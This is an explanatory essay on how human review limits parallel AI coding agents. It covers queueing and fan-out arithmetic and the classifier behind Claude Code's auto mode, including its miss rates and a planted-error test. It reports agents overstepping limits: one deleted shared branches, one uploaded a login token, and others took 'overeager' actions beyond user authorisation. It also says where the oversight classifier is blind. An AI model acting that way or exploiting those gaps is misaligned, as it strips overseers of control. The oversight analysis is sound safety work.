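# Human review as a bottleneck when many AI agents work in parallel

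## What an approval gate is and how parallel agents overload it

An approval gate is a point where an action or a change waits until a reviewer accepts or rejects it. Companies place these gates around AI agents, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines as systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent assigned to fix a faulty program searches the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. Along the way, it may alter a database or send a message. Some of its mistakes will be harmful, and the gate gives a person the chance to stop them in time.

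An approval gate works only while the reviewer can keep up. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that software review used to keep pace without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. People still read at the same speed, but an agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

Agents can also run in parallel, which means starting many copies at once, each with its own task and usually its own copy of the files so that they don't overwrite each other's work. A user can open several sessions by hand, or one agent can start helpers (subagents) and collect their results. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents in one session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld,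 2026) reports an estimate from Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for the coding product Kiro at Amazon's cloud division, that a single engineer on the team may have as many as 50 agents running at once. *Multiagent coding is the future* (Kalzumeus Software, 2026) describes a programmer's move from two or three sessions, the most that was manageable by hand, to a hedge fund's in-house tool that runs from two to over a hundred copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude on one machine. By that account, a new agent joins within seconds of a short text message, while hiring a developer takes weeks.

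These reports come from enthusiasts, and 50 agents is a peak, not an average. But the trend is clearly upward, and better tools increase the number of agents a developer can supervise. In *ParallelPilot*, Hosn (2026) gave 16 developers a planning screen and a dashboard for their parallel sessions. They completed 63% more tickets in short coding tasks and supervised an average of one more agent at peak, but reported no significant improvement in how well they could control or redirect the agents.

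### Where a person can check the work

The strictest approval gate pauses the agent before each action, such as running a command or deleting a file, until the user approves it. This can prevent harm outright, but a single task may contain dozens of actions, and each one interrupts somebody. A coarser gate requires approval only once, before the work starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user launches a scripted run from the command line, Claude Code can show the planned phases and offer to start, display the script, or cancel. For some saved scripts, it also offers an option to skip this prompt in the future. One approval launches the whole group of subagents, though permission rules still govern what each of them does.

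Software teams more often put the gate at the end of a task. A project keeps one shared copy of its code, and contributors work on separate copies. A contributor with a finished change opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to the shared code. According to *About pull requests* from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, the pull request's page shows the changed lines, colleagues comment on them, automated tests run, and the contributor revises. Someone then merges the change into the shared code. A pull request interrupts people less often than a prompt before every action, but it may contain hours of an agent's work and take correspondingly longer to check.

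A person can also check afterwards, by reading logs, sampling merged changes, or watching for faults and reversing whatever caused them. The work doesn't wait for these checks, so they aren't gates. Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on whether mistakes can be undone. Kam's team uses an old Amazon distinction between "two-way doors", decisions that are easy to reverse, and "one-way doors", which are not. Add-on apps for Kiro are two-way doors, and the team wants as many as possible. Doerrfeld writes that the team gives more thought to how Kiro handles memory, because that becomes hard to change once customers rely on it.

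Designers don't have to set every gate in advance. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a system that always stops at certain actions and also calls for a person when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. Adding gates does not always make a system safer, because frequent or rushed approval requests can, according to the paper, lower the quality of review.

### Review capacity and load

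Review capacity is the number of items a reviewer or a team can check properly in a given time. Load is the rate at which items arrive divided by that capacity. A reviewer who needs 10 minutes per item has a capacity of 6 items an hour. If 3 items arrive each hour, the load is 0.5.

Suppose each agent produces one item every 4 hours on average, at random moments, and one reviewer handles the items in order of arrival. Reviews average 10 minutes, but their length varies at random. Under the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean time in hours from submission to verdict is 1/(capacity − arrival rate), with both rates in items per hour.

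| Agents | Items arriving per hour | Load | Mean number of items in the system | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 5 | 0.83 | 5 | 1 hour |
| 23 | 5.75 | 0.96 | 23 | 4 hours |
| 24 | 6 | 1.00 | never settles | never settles |

With 20 agents, the reviewer is still free for 10 minutes in every hour. Adding three more agents quadruples the delay, because the reviewer cannot save idle minutes for later, when several items arrive together. At 24 agents, arrivals match capacity exactly, so the reviewer has no spare time to clear chance backlogs and the average queue grows without limit. With 50 agents, Kam's figure, 12.5 items would arrive each hour, and the reviewer would end an eight-hour day about 52 items behind, which is nearly nine hours of further work.

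The delays depend on the assumptions, while the breaking point at load 1 does not. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula in which the wait before review is the product of three terms:

wait = [load/(1 − load)] × [(1 + c²)/2] × mean checking time

Here c² measures how much checking times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). If every item took exactly 10 minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait with 20 agents would fall from 50 minutes to 25. If most items took five minutes and a few took half a day, the wait would be far longer than 50 minutes.

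Bartolucci and Vivo also count the time spent repairing errors that slip past the reviewer, work that often falls to the same people. In their illustration, a reviewer spends half an hour on each AI draft, 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses, and repairs raise the average human time per draft to 0.85 hours. A manager who measured only the half-hour would underestimate the load by about 40%. The figures don't come from a real team, but the accounting applies to any team that repairs its own mistakes.

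### Amdahl's law

Review limits the gain from agents even when no queue forms. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors: speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part took up the time. For agents and reviewers it reads

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

where s is the share of the original time spent on review and k is the speed-up of everything else. Take a job of 40 hours, of which 8 are review, so that s = 0.2. If agents do the other 32 hours of work ten times faster, those shrink to 3.2 and the job takes 11.2 hours. The gain is about 3.6, well short of ten, and review has gone from a fifth of the time to over two thirds. With infinitely fast agents the 8 hours would remain, so the gain can never exceed 5.

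In the same calculation, if the agents' speedup stays at tenfold but review falls from 8 hours to 4, the job takes 7.2 hours, making it about 5.6 times faster overall. Halving review time saves more time than any further speedup of the agents could. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies Amdahl's law to the company's own work, where human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code rose.

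A well-known reply to Amdahl's law is to give the extra processors a bigger problem, so that the part nobody can speed up becomes a smaller share of the whole. This works less well for review if more output needs more checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes that people must inspect at least a fixed fraction of what agents produce, so human effort grows in proportion to the task. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the task still doubled the effort. Liang concedes that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The most questionable assumption is that a person must do the checking. Liang accepts that human checking could stop growing with the task where a test or a formal proof can establish that the output is right.

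### Responses to overload

Load can be written out as

load = (items arriving per hour × share that people check × hours per check)/number of reviewers

With 50 agents, one reviewer and a 10-minute check of every item, the result is about 2.1. An organisation in that position has to change at least one of the four quantities.

The organisation can let the agents wait, or run fewer of them. If each of the 50 agents stops after submitting an item and resumes only on the verdict, the queue cannot grow past 50, but the reviewer still clears 6 items an hour. Each agent then works for 4 hours and waits for about 4 hours and 20 minutes. Capping the number of agents at 20 gives a mean delay of one hour. Either way, every item is fully checked, but the organisation gives up much of the output it bought the agents for. A milder measure is to group small changes. The programmer in the Kalzumeus Software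 account instructed agents to batch quick fixes every few hours. That saves the overhead of many small pull requests, though somebody still has to read the same lines.

Adding reviewers works, but the cost rises with the number of agents. With one reviewer, the queue for 24 agents keeps growing. A second would bring the mean time down to about 13 minutes, and 50 agents would need at least three reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the limit often lies with a few senior reviewers or specialists, whom a company cannot add as quickly as it can start another agent.

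Spending less time on each item improves the dashboard figures most, but it raises the miss rate, the share of harmful items that pass the check. At 4 minutes an item, one reviewer clears 15 an hour and the mean time for 50 agents drops to 24 minutes, but only properly checked items count toward capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the first minutes of a review catch the most errors and later minutes progressively fewer, so a small cut in review time may raise the miss rate only slightly, while a large cut may raise it a great deal.

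Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as routine requests pile up, has the same effect without anyone choosing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that this loss of scrutiny can go on long before any visible failure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% less in comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period. Fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could a justified growth in trust, and approval rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

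Checking fewer items keeps the full 10 minutes for those that matter. If people see 40% of the work of 50 agents, load falls to 0.83 and the mean delay for those items to an hour. The sorting, or triage, should send people the items with the greatest expected harm. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model a reviewer who weighs the costs skips any draft whose probability of error lies below

threshold = θ/(κK)

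where θ is the cost of reviewer time to everything else in the queue, κ the effectiveness of checking and K the loss from an error that escapes. Congestion raises θ and with it the threshold. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold climbs from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. More drafts pass unread exactly when more of them are bad, and no one in the model is tired or careless.

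The remaining response is to have machines do the checking. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes a second model that reviews each change before merge as a common answer to the bottleneck. An automated reviewer can comment and leave the verdict to a person, which may shorten each human check, or it can accept and block changes itself, which takes items out of the human queue. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for full automation. It claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, and that human review of agent-written code is a dead end because the queue grows as agents raise productivity.

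The arithmetic behind that second claim is sound. The first depends on miss rates, and passing an automatic check is weaker evidence than it seems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* reports that stricter tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of 14,446 code changes by 39 agents that had passed a benchmark's original tests. To replace the human reviewer, an automated reviewer has to catch changes like these, which look finished but are wrong.

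## How much checking one person can do: robot supervision and code inspection

How many agents one person can review depends on how long the person must spend on each agent and how long the agent can then work without attention. Robotics researchers began measuring both in the early 2000s, as robots became independent enough for one operator to run several. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

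### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the performance back up. From these two,

fan-out = (neglect time/interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it works, the operator can attend to six other robots for 5 minutes each, so one operator can supervise seven robots without keeping any waiting, but with eight, one would always be waiting.

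*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) extended the idea of fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, to teams of different kinds of robots. One person can manage such a team only if each robot's neglect time, the time it can run unattended, is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. A robot that can run alone for only 10 minutes cannot share an operator with one that takes 15 minutes to service, even if the second robot then runs by itself all day. Neglect time also depends on the operator's standard, because an operator who requires better performance has to return to each robot sooner and can therefore manage fewer of them.

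The formula also applies to coding agents that stop and wait for review. If an agent works for 4 hours and then needs a 10-minute review, one reviewer can keep 25 of them running. Kam estimated a peak of 50 agents per engineer at Amazon. If each of those agents needed 10 minutes of attention at a time, it would have to work unattended for 490 minutes, or just over eight hours, between reviews for one engineer to keep up.

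In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood measured how many robots one person could control at once, using simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. They gave each of eight participants 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. The participants competed for prize money because some of the paid volunteers in earlier trials had barely tried.

| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% of the maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% blocked |
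|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The cleverer robots raised fan-out because they worked longer between commands. The operator's effort per interaction, which Olsen and Wood calculated from the other two quantities, hardly changed between robot types. Making the bouncing robots five times as fast lowered fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, because they ran into the next obstacle sooner. Likewise, a coding agent that does the same work in half the time comes back for review about twice as often.

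How long operators left a robot alone also depended on how much they trusted it. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run unattended until they got stuck. This gave much longer times than they saw in practice, because operators stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or doubted that the robot could get out of it.

### Waiting and regaining context

The basic formula describes an operator who notices every problem immediately and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

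fan-out = neglect time/(interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the 30-minute example waits 5 minutes before the operator gets to it, fan-out drops from 7 to 4.

Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, on a simulated mission with four drones. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the calmer scenario and 72% in the busier one.

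When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, their predictions of how many drones one person could handle fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the operator's software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that unnoticed problems matter, because they were the main cause of waiting under both workloads.

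Even an operator who notices everything needs some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the 30-minute example, four robots keep the operator busy 57% of the time and a fifth raises this to 71%, so the practical limit is four or five robots instead of seven.

An operator spends part of each interaction working out what the robot was doing and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich thought regaining this context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Software can choose which robot the operator should look at next, but the operator still has to understand the situation, and may need longer without knowing why the software chose that robot. If this adds 2 minutes (an invented figure) to each 5-minute interaction, fan-out in the example falls from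 7 to about 5.3. Cummings and Mitchell tried to measure the time spent reorienting, but they could not tell from mouse movements when an operator had finished reorienting and begun solving the problem.

Roboticists still plan with these ratios. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, estimates that a drone needs attention about every 263 seconds and that a manual intervention takes about 38 seconds, including 5 to grasp the situation. If every intervention were manual, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning manual tasks would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. That figure is an average scaled up from a single robot, and several robots could still need help at the same moment.

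### Supervising several coding agents

Few direct measurements exist for coding agents, and they are much closer to the maze results than to 50. In Hosn's experiment, the 16 developers ran an average of 2.31 agents at their peak with ordinary tools and 3.25 with the planning screen and dashboard. The tasks held these numbers down, because each project had only six tickets, some of which depended on each other, and a session lasted 20 minutes. Fifteen of the 16 developers also rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

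More experienced users didn't report much higher numbers. Hosn also interviewed 14 people who regularly worked this way, and eight of them usually had three sessions open. Their maximums ranged from three to eight sessions at once, except for one person who had sent small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. Their complaints were similar to those of the drone operators. They missed alerts while absorbed in one session, forgot what they had asked another to do, and found agents that had been waiting for an answer.

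The experiment shows how many agents people can keep working, but not how much they can review, because participants didn't have to review code, handle pull requests or merge changes. Checking the results properly would take more time. Hosn cites a measurement of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, against about 5 for an average adult reader, so one agent writes six to nine times faster than a person can read. A reviewer can skip much of that output, such as the agent's running commentary, but has to examine the finished code.

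### How fast people can inspect code

Unlike a stalled robot, which eventually shows that it needs help, a faulty code change can look finished. Studies of code inspection therefore measure how many defects reviewers find at a given speed.

The best-known limits come from the technology company Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months ending in 2006. CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever* summarises data from 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when they reviewed more than 200 lines at once, and the article recommends an absolute maximum of 400. It also recommends going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. A session should last no more than 60 to 90 minutes, because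 concentration starts to drop after that.

Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco used, did the analysis, and the data have weaknesses. In a blog post about the study, Conley explains that the defect records were not fully reliable, so the analysts counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Different reviewers sometimes spent very different amounts of time on the same code, and the study found no clear reason why.

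The speed limit also rests on a correlation. Fast reviewers may find few defects per line because they move quickly through code that has few to find. A planted-error test, which adds known defects to the code under review, could show whether they are missing defects through carelessness. The limits are still plausible, but they describe good practice better than ordinary behaviour. Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few huge changes may account for much of that.

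Google's reviews were much smaller. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at the company, along with 44 survey responses and 12 interviews. The median change was 24 lines long, and the median developer reviewed four changes a week. Souati (2025), in a summary of the study with the same title, reports that developers spent about three hours a week reviewing.

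These figures give very different estimates of how long one review takes. At the Cisco pace of 400 to 500 lines an hour, a 24-line change takes about 3 minutes to review. Dividing Google's three hours by four changes gives 45 minutes, but this is a rough estimate because it may mix an average with a median, and the three hours may include discussion and second looks at revised code. A 10-minute review falls between the two estimates and, at the Cisco pace, covers roughly 67 to 83 lines.

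Reading code is faster than inspecting it. Hosn cites 20 to 40 lines a minute for a focused human reader, or 1,200 to 2,400 lines an hour. That is well above the speed at which, according to the Cisco guidance, a reviewer is no longer inspecting the code. A manager who set review times from reading speed would therefore overestimate capacity several times over.

Not every defect that a reviewer finds would have caused harm. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters of them had no effect on the software's visible behavior. Fixing them was still useful because it made the code easier to understand and change, but the number of defects found per hour is a poor measure of how many dangerous changes a reviewer would stop.

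### The share of working time that goes to review

Most people who review code have other work to do. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about their previous working week and their ideal one. They had spent about 5% of their time on code review and wanted to spend somewhat more. Houck (2026), who co-wrote that paper, puts the ideal share at about 7% in *What are code reviews even for?* and argues that asking developers to review more than they do is not a sustainable answer to the growing volume of code.

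Only 8% of the 6,000 developers invited to take the survey gave complete answers. They all worked for one company and estimated their own hours during a company-wide security drive. But the survey's figure is at least in line with Google's three hours, which is 7.5% of a 40-hour week.

The 7% figure may not be a ceiling, because it is what developers wanted in 2024, when they still wrote much of the code themselves. In the same survey, writing new code took about 11% of the week and debugging about 9%. If agents took over both and developers spent the saved time on review, review's share of the week would rise from 5% to about 25%. Developers might not enjoy this, because Kumar and colleagues found that those who spent more time on review than they wanted were less satisfied with their week.

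### A worked attention budget

At a load of 1, the number of reviewers a company needs is the daily hours of checking divided by the hours each person reviews per day.

At 10 minutes each, checking 30,000 changes a day, a figure from Anthropic's own code, would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people reviewing for eight hours a day. If developers spend 7% of an eight-hour day on review, about 34 minutes each, the company would need about 8,900 of them.

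| Minutes per change | Share checked | Hours of review per day | Full-time reviewers | Developers giving 7% of their day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 5,000 | 625 | 8,900 |
| 3 | 100% | 1,500 | 188 | 2,700 |
| 45 | 100% | 22,500 | 2,813 | 40,200 |
| 10 | 40% | 2,000 | 250 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 10% | 500 | 63 | 890 |
| 3 | 10% | 150 | 19 | 270 |

The time per change is the weakest input. The 10 minutes are an assumption, and the low and high estimates of 3 and 45 minutes come from dividing averages from the same study or from two different ones. The range from 3 to 45 minutes alone changes the answer by a factor of 15. The 7% comes from a survey, but it measures a preference; at 25%, the number of developers needed in the first row would fall from 8,900 to 2,500. The company decides what share of changes to check. The table assumes that every change takes the same time to check, which won't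 be true if people see only the riskiest ones.

The calculation also assumes that one person reviews each change once. Assuming one reviewer is fair, since fewer than a quarter of changes at Google had more than one, but it is optimistic to assume that nobody looks again after the author revises the change. The 625 reviewers would also have no slack. Keeping them busy less than 70% of the time, the figure Cummings and Mitchell cite, would take about 890 full-time reviewers.

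A company can also calculate how much review its existing staff can do. A thousand developers who each spend 7% of their day on review provide 560 hours. At 10 minutes a change, they can check 3,360 changes, or 11% of the 30,000. If they checked every change in the same time, they would have about 67 seconds for each, enough for seven to nine lines of code at the recommended Cisco pace.

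## Permission prompts in Claude Code

The attention budget above assumes that reviewers spend their available minutes checking. Permission prompts, which stop an agent before each action until the user approves it, test that assumption most directly. Claude Code originally required approval for most commands and file edits. Each prompt takes seconds to answer, but a user can get dozens or hundreds in a working day. During 2026, Anthropic replaced the user as the default reviewer with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked.

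### Why Anthropic replaced the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Users who tired of the prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage commands can do, but a sandbox takes work to configure, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. They could also turn off the prompts and let the agent act without approval. Anthropic had reason to worry about agents running without prompts, because its internal incident log included an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches (separate lines of work on the code) and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster.

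Auto mode, the product name for the classifier, was the middle option. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for Team plan customers. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, it was the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time.

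By August the approval rate was 97%, and many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything its user can. It is not clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. Blanket rules covered about 48% of users in the first case and about 24% in the second. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Without a classifier, these users would in practice have had no check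 at all.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had allowed every command beginning with "python". Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. Since April 2026, users have been able to leave that approval to a second agent, Auto-review. In the company's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In the load formula, the share of actions that people check fell from 7.2% to 0.03%. The coding tool Cursor also has an automated reviewer because, as Gomes and McPeak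 write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, most of Claude Code's actions never reach its classifier. The software allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those later. It also allows whatever the user's narrower rules permit, but it suspends blanket allow-rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The classifier checks the rest, mainly shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

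The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second verdict is final. The model compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". If the agent responds by deleting a batch of branches from the shared server, the classifier should block it, because the deletion is hard to undo and the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

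The classifier in this design receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command it should block. It removes the results because they may contain hostile instructions from a file or web page.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the manual prompts return. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. When nobody was at the keyboard to answer prompts, the March version of Claude Code ended the run at this threshold. Under the current rules, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent skips the action and keeps working.

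The classifier also checks subagents working in parallel. It reviews each task before a subagent starts it, the subagent's actions, and the finished work before the parent agent reads the report. No user could answer prompts for all of these checks across hundreds of subagents.

Anthropic published these error rates with the March version:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
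| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out sensitive data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use by reducing false alarms. With the first stage alone, the classifier would block about one harmless action in twelve. With both stages, the rate is 0.4%, so a session would need around 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty false alarms. However, the second stage also raises the miss rate, most visibly on overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% miss rate on these actions comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial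 improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action.

Outside researchers found larger gaps. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of the gate on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, and 81% of the risky actions got through. Many were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design. The requests were meant to be hard, so the 81% figure doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use. But the result shows that the classifier's miss rate understates the share of risky actions that get through when some never reach the classifier.

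Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request could end in harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. Both the agent and the classifier ran on models from other companies, so the figures do not measure the product Anthropic sells. But the reason the classifier missed some harmful commands should also apply to that product. The classifier judges a command by its text, which may reveal little about its effect. For example, "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that is not named in the command.

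### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic presented the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may, but the figure alone cannot show it. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = (1 − d) × (1 − r) + d × m

Here d is the share of prompts that are dangerous, r is the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses, and m is the miss rate. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and the user never refuses a harmless one. A user who catches every dangerous command then approves 99.9% of prompts, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A small change in r would hide this difference of 0.1 percentage points. Judged by approval rate, automated reviewers look even more careless, since Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests that reach it.

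Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people give plans more thought than commands. But users who reject a plan can stay in planning and tell the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably ordinary editing rather than safety decisions. The figures also don't measure how many dangerous commands users miss.

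### The planted-error test

Measuring a miss rate requires knowing which items are bad, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment provided by the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

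The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

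One compromise is to keep the person as a second check behind the classifier. The second column shows that testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, about 5%, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. Testers might have paid even less attention if they had known that a classifier was also checking.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is stronger evidence of approval fatigue than a rising approval rate, because the planted commands were known to be dangerous. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic also did not publish how many testers were in the late group or explain how the vendor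 chose when to plant the command.

Users who run agents in parallel reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. At a hypothetical rate of ten prompts per agent per hour, a user with one agent sees 50 prompts in five hours, while a user with ten agents sees 50 in half an hour.

Fatigue nevertheless explains the smaller part of the failure. Even early in a session, testers let through about five dangerous commands in six. They may not have read the prompts or recognised the danger. They also may not have cared, because nothing of theirs was at risk, and this is the test's main weakness. Olsen and Wood had to offer prizes in their robot experiments after some paid volunteers barely tried. A developer whose own customer database is at stake would probably beat the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, but would need a rate six and a half times as high to match the classifier. On the other hand, people tend to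 be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, which would make 13.6% too high.

The classifier's 89% is also hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic gave no such rate for these sessions, but the 0.4% it measured in March suggests that the classifier was not blocking indiscriminately. The 89% doesn't show an improvement on the March version, which caught 83% of overeager actions, because the August commands were clearly dangerous, while the March cases depended largely on what the user had consented to.

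Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and it sells the product that the result favours. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed with the central point that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Anthropic itself arranged the outside testing it cites. In one test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

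### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions where users were doing their own work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live customer database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other level of severity.

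This avoids the artificial setting of the planted-error test but lacks its controlled comparison. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have differed in experience or type of work. In some manual sessions, a blanket allow-rule may have let commands through without a prompt. A model did the grading, and Anthropic did not report how often its grades matched a person's.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. That could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and give the safety systems more to flag. The comparison is reasonable evidence that manual prompts, as people use them, don't prevent much serious harm, but it is weaker evidence for the exact ratio.

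### Is the interface to blame?

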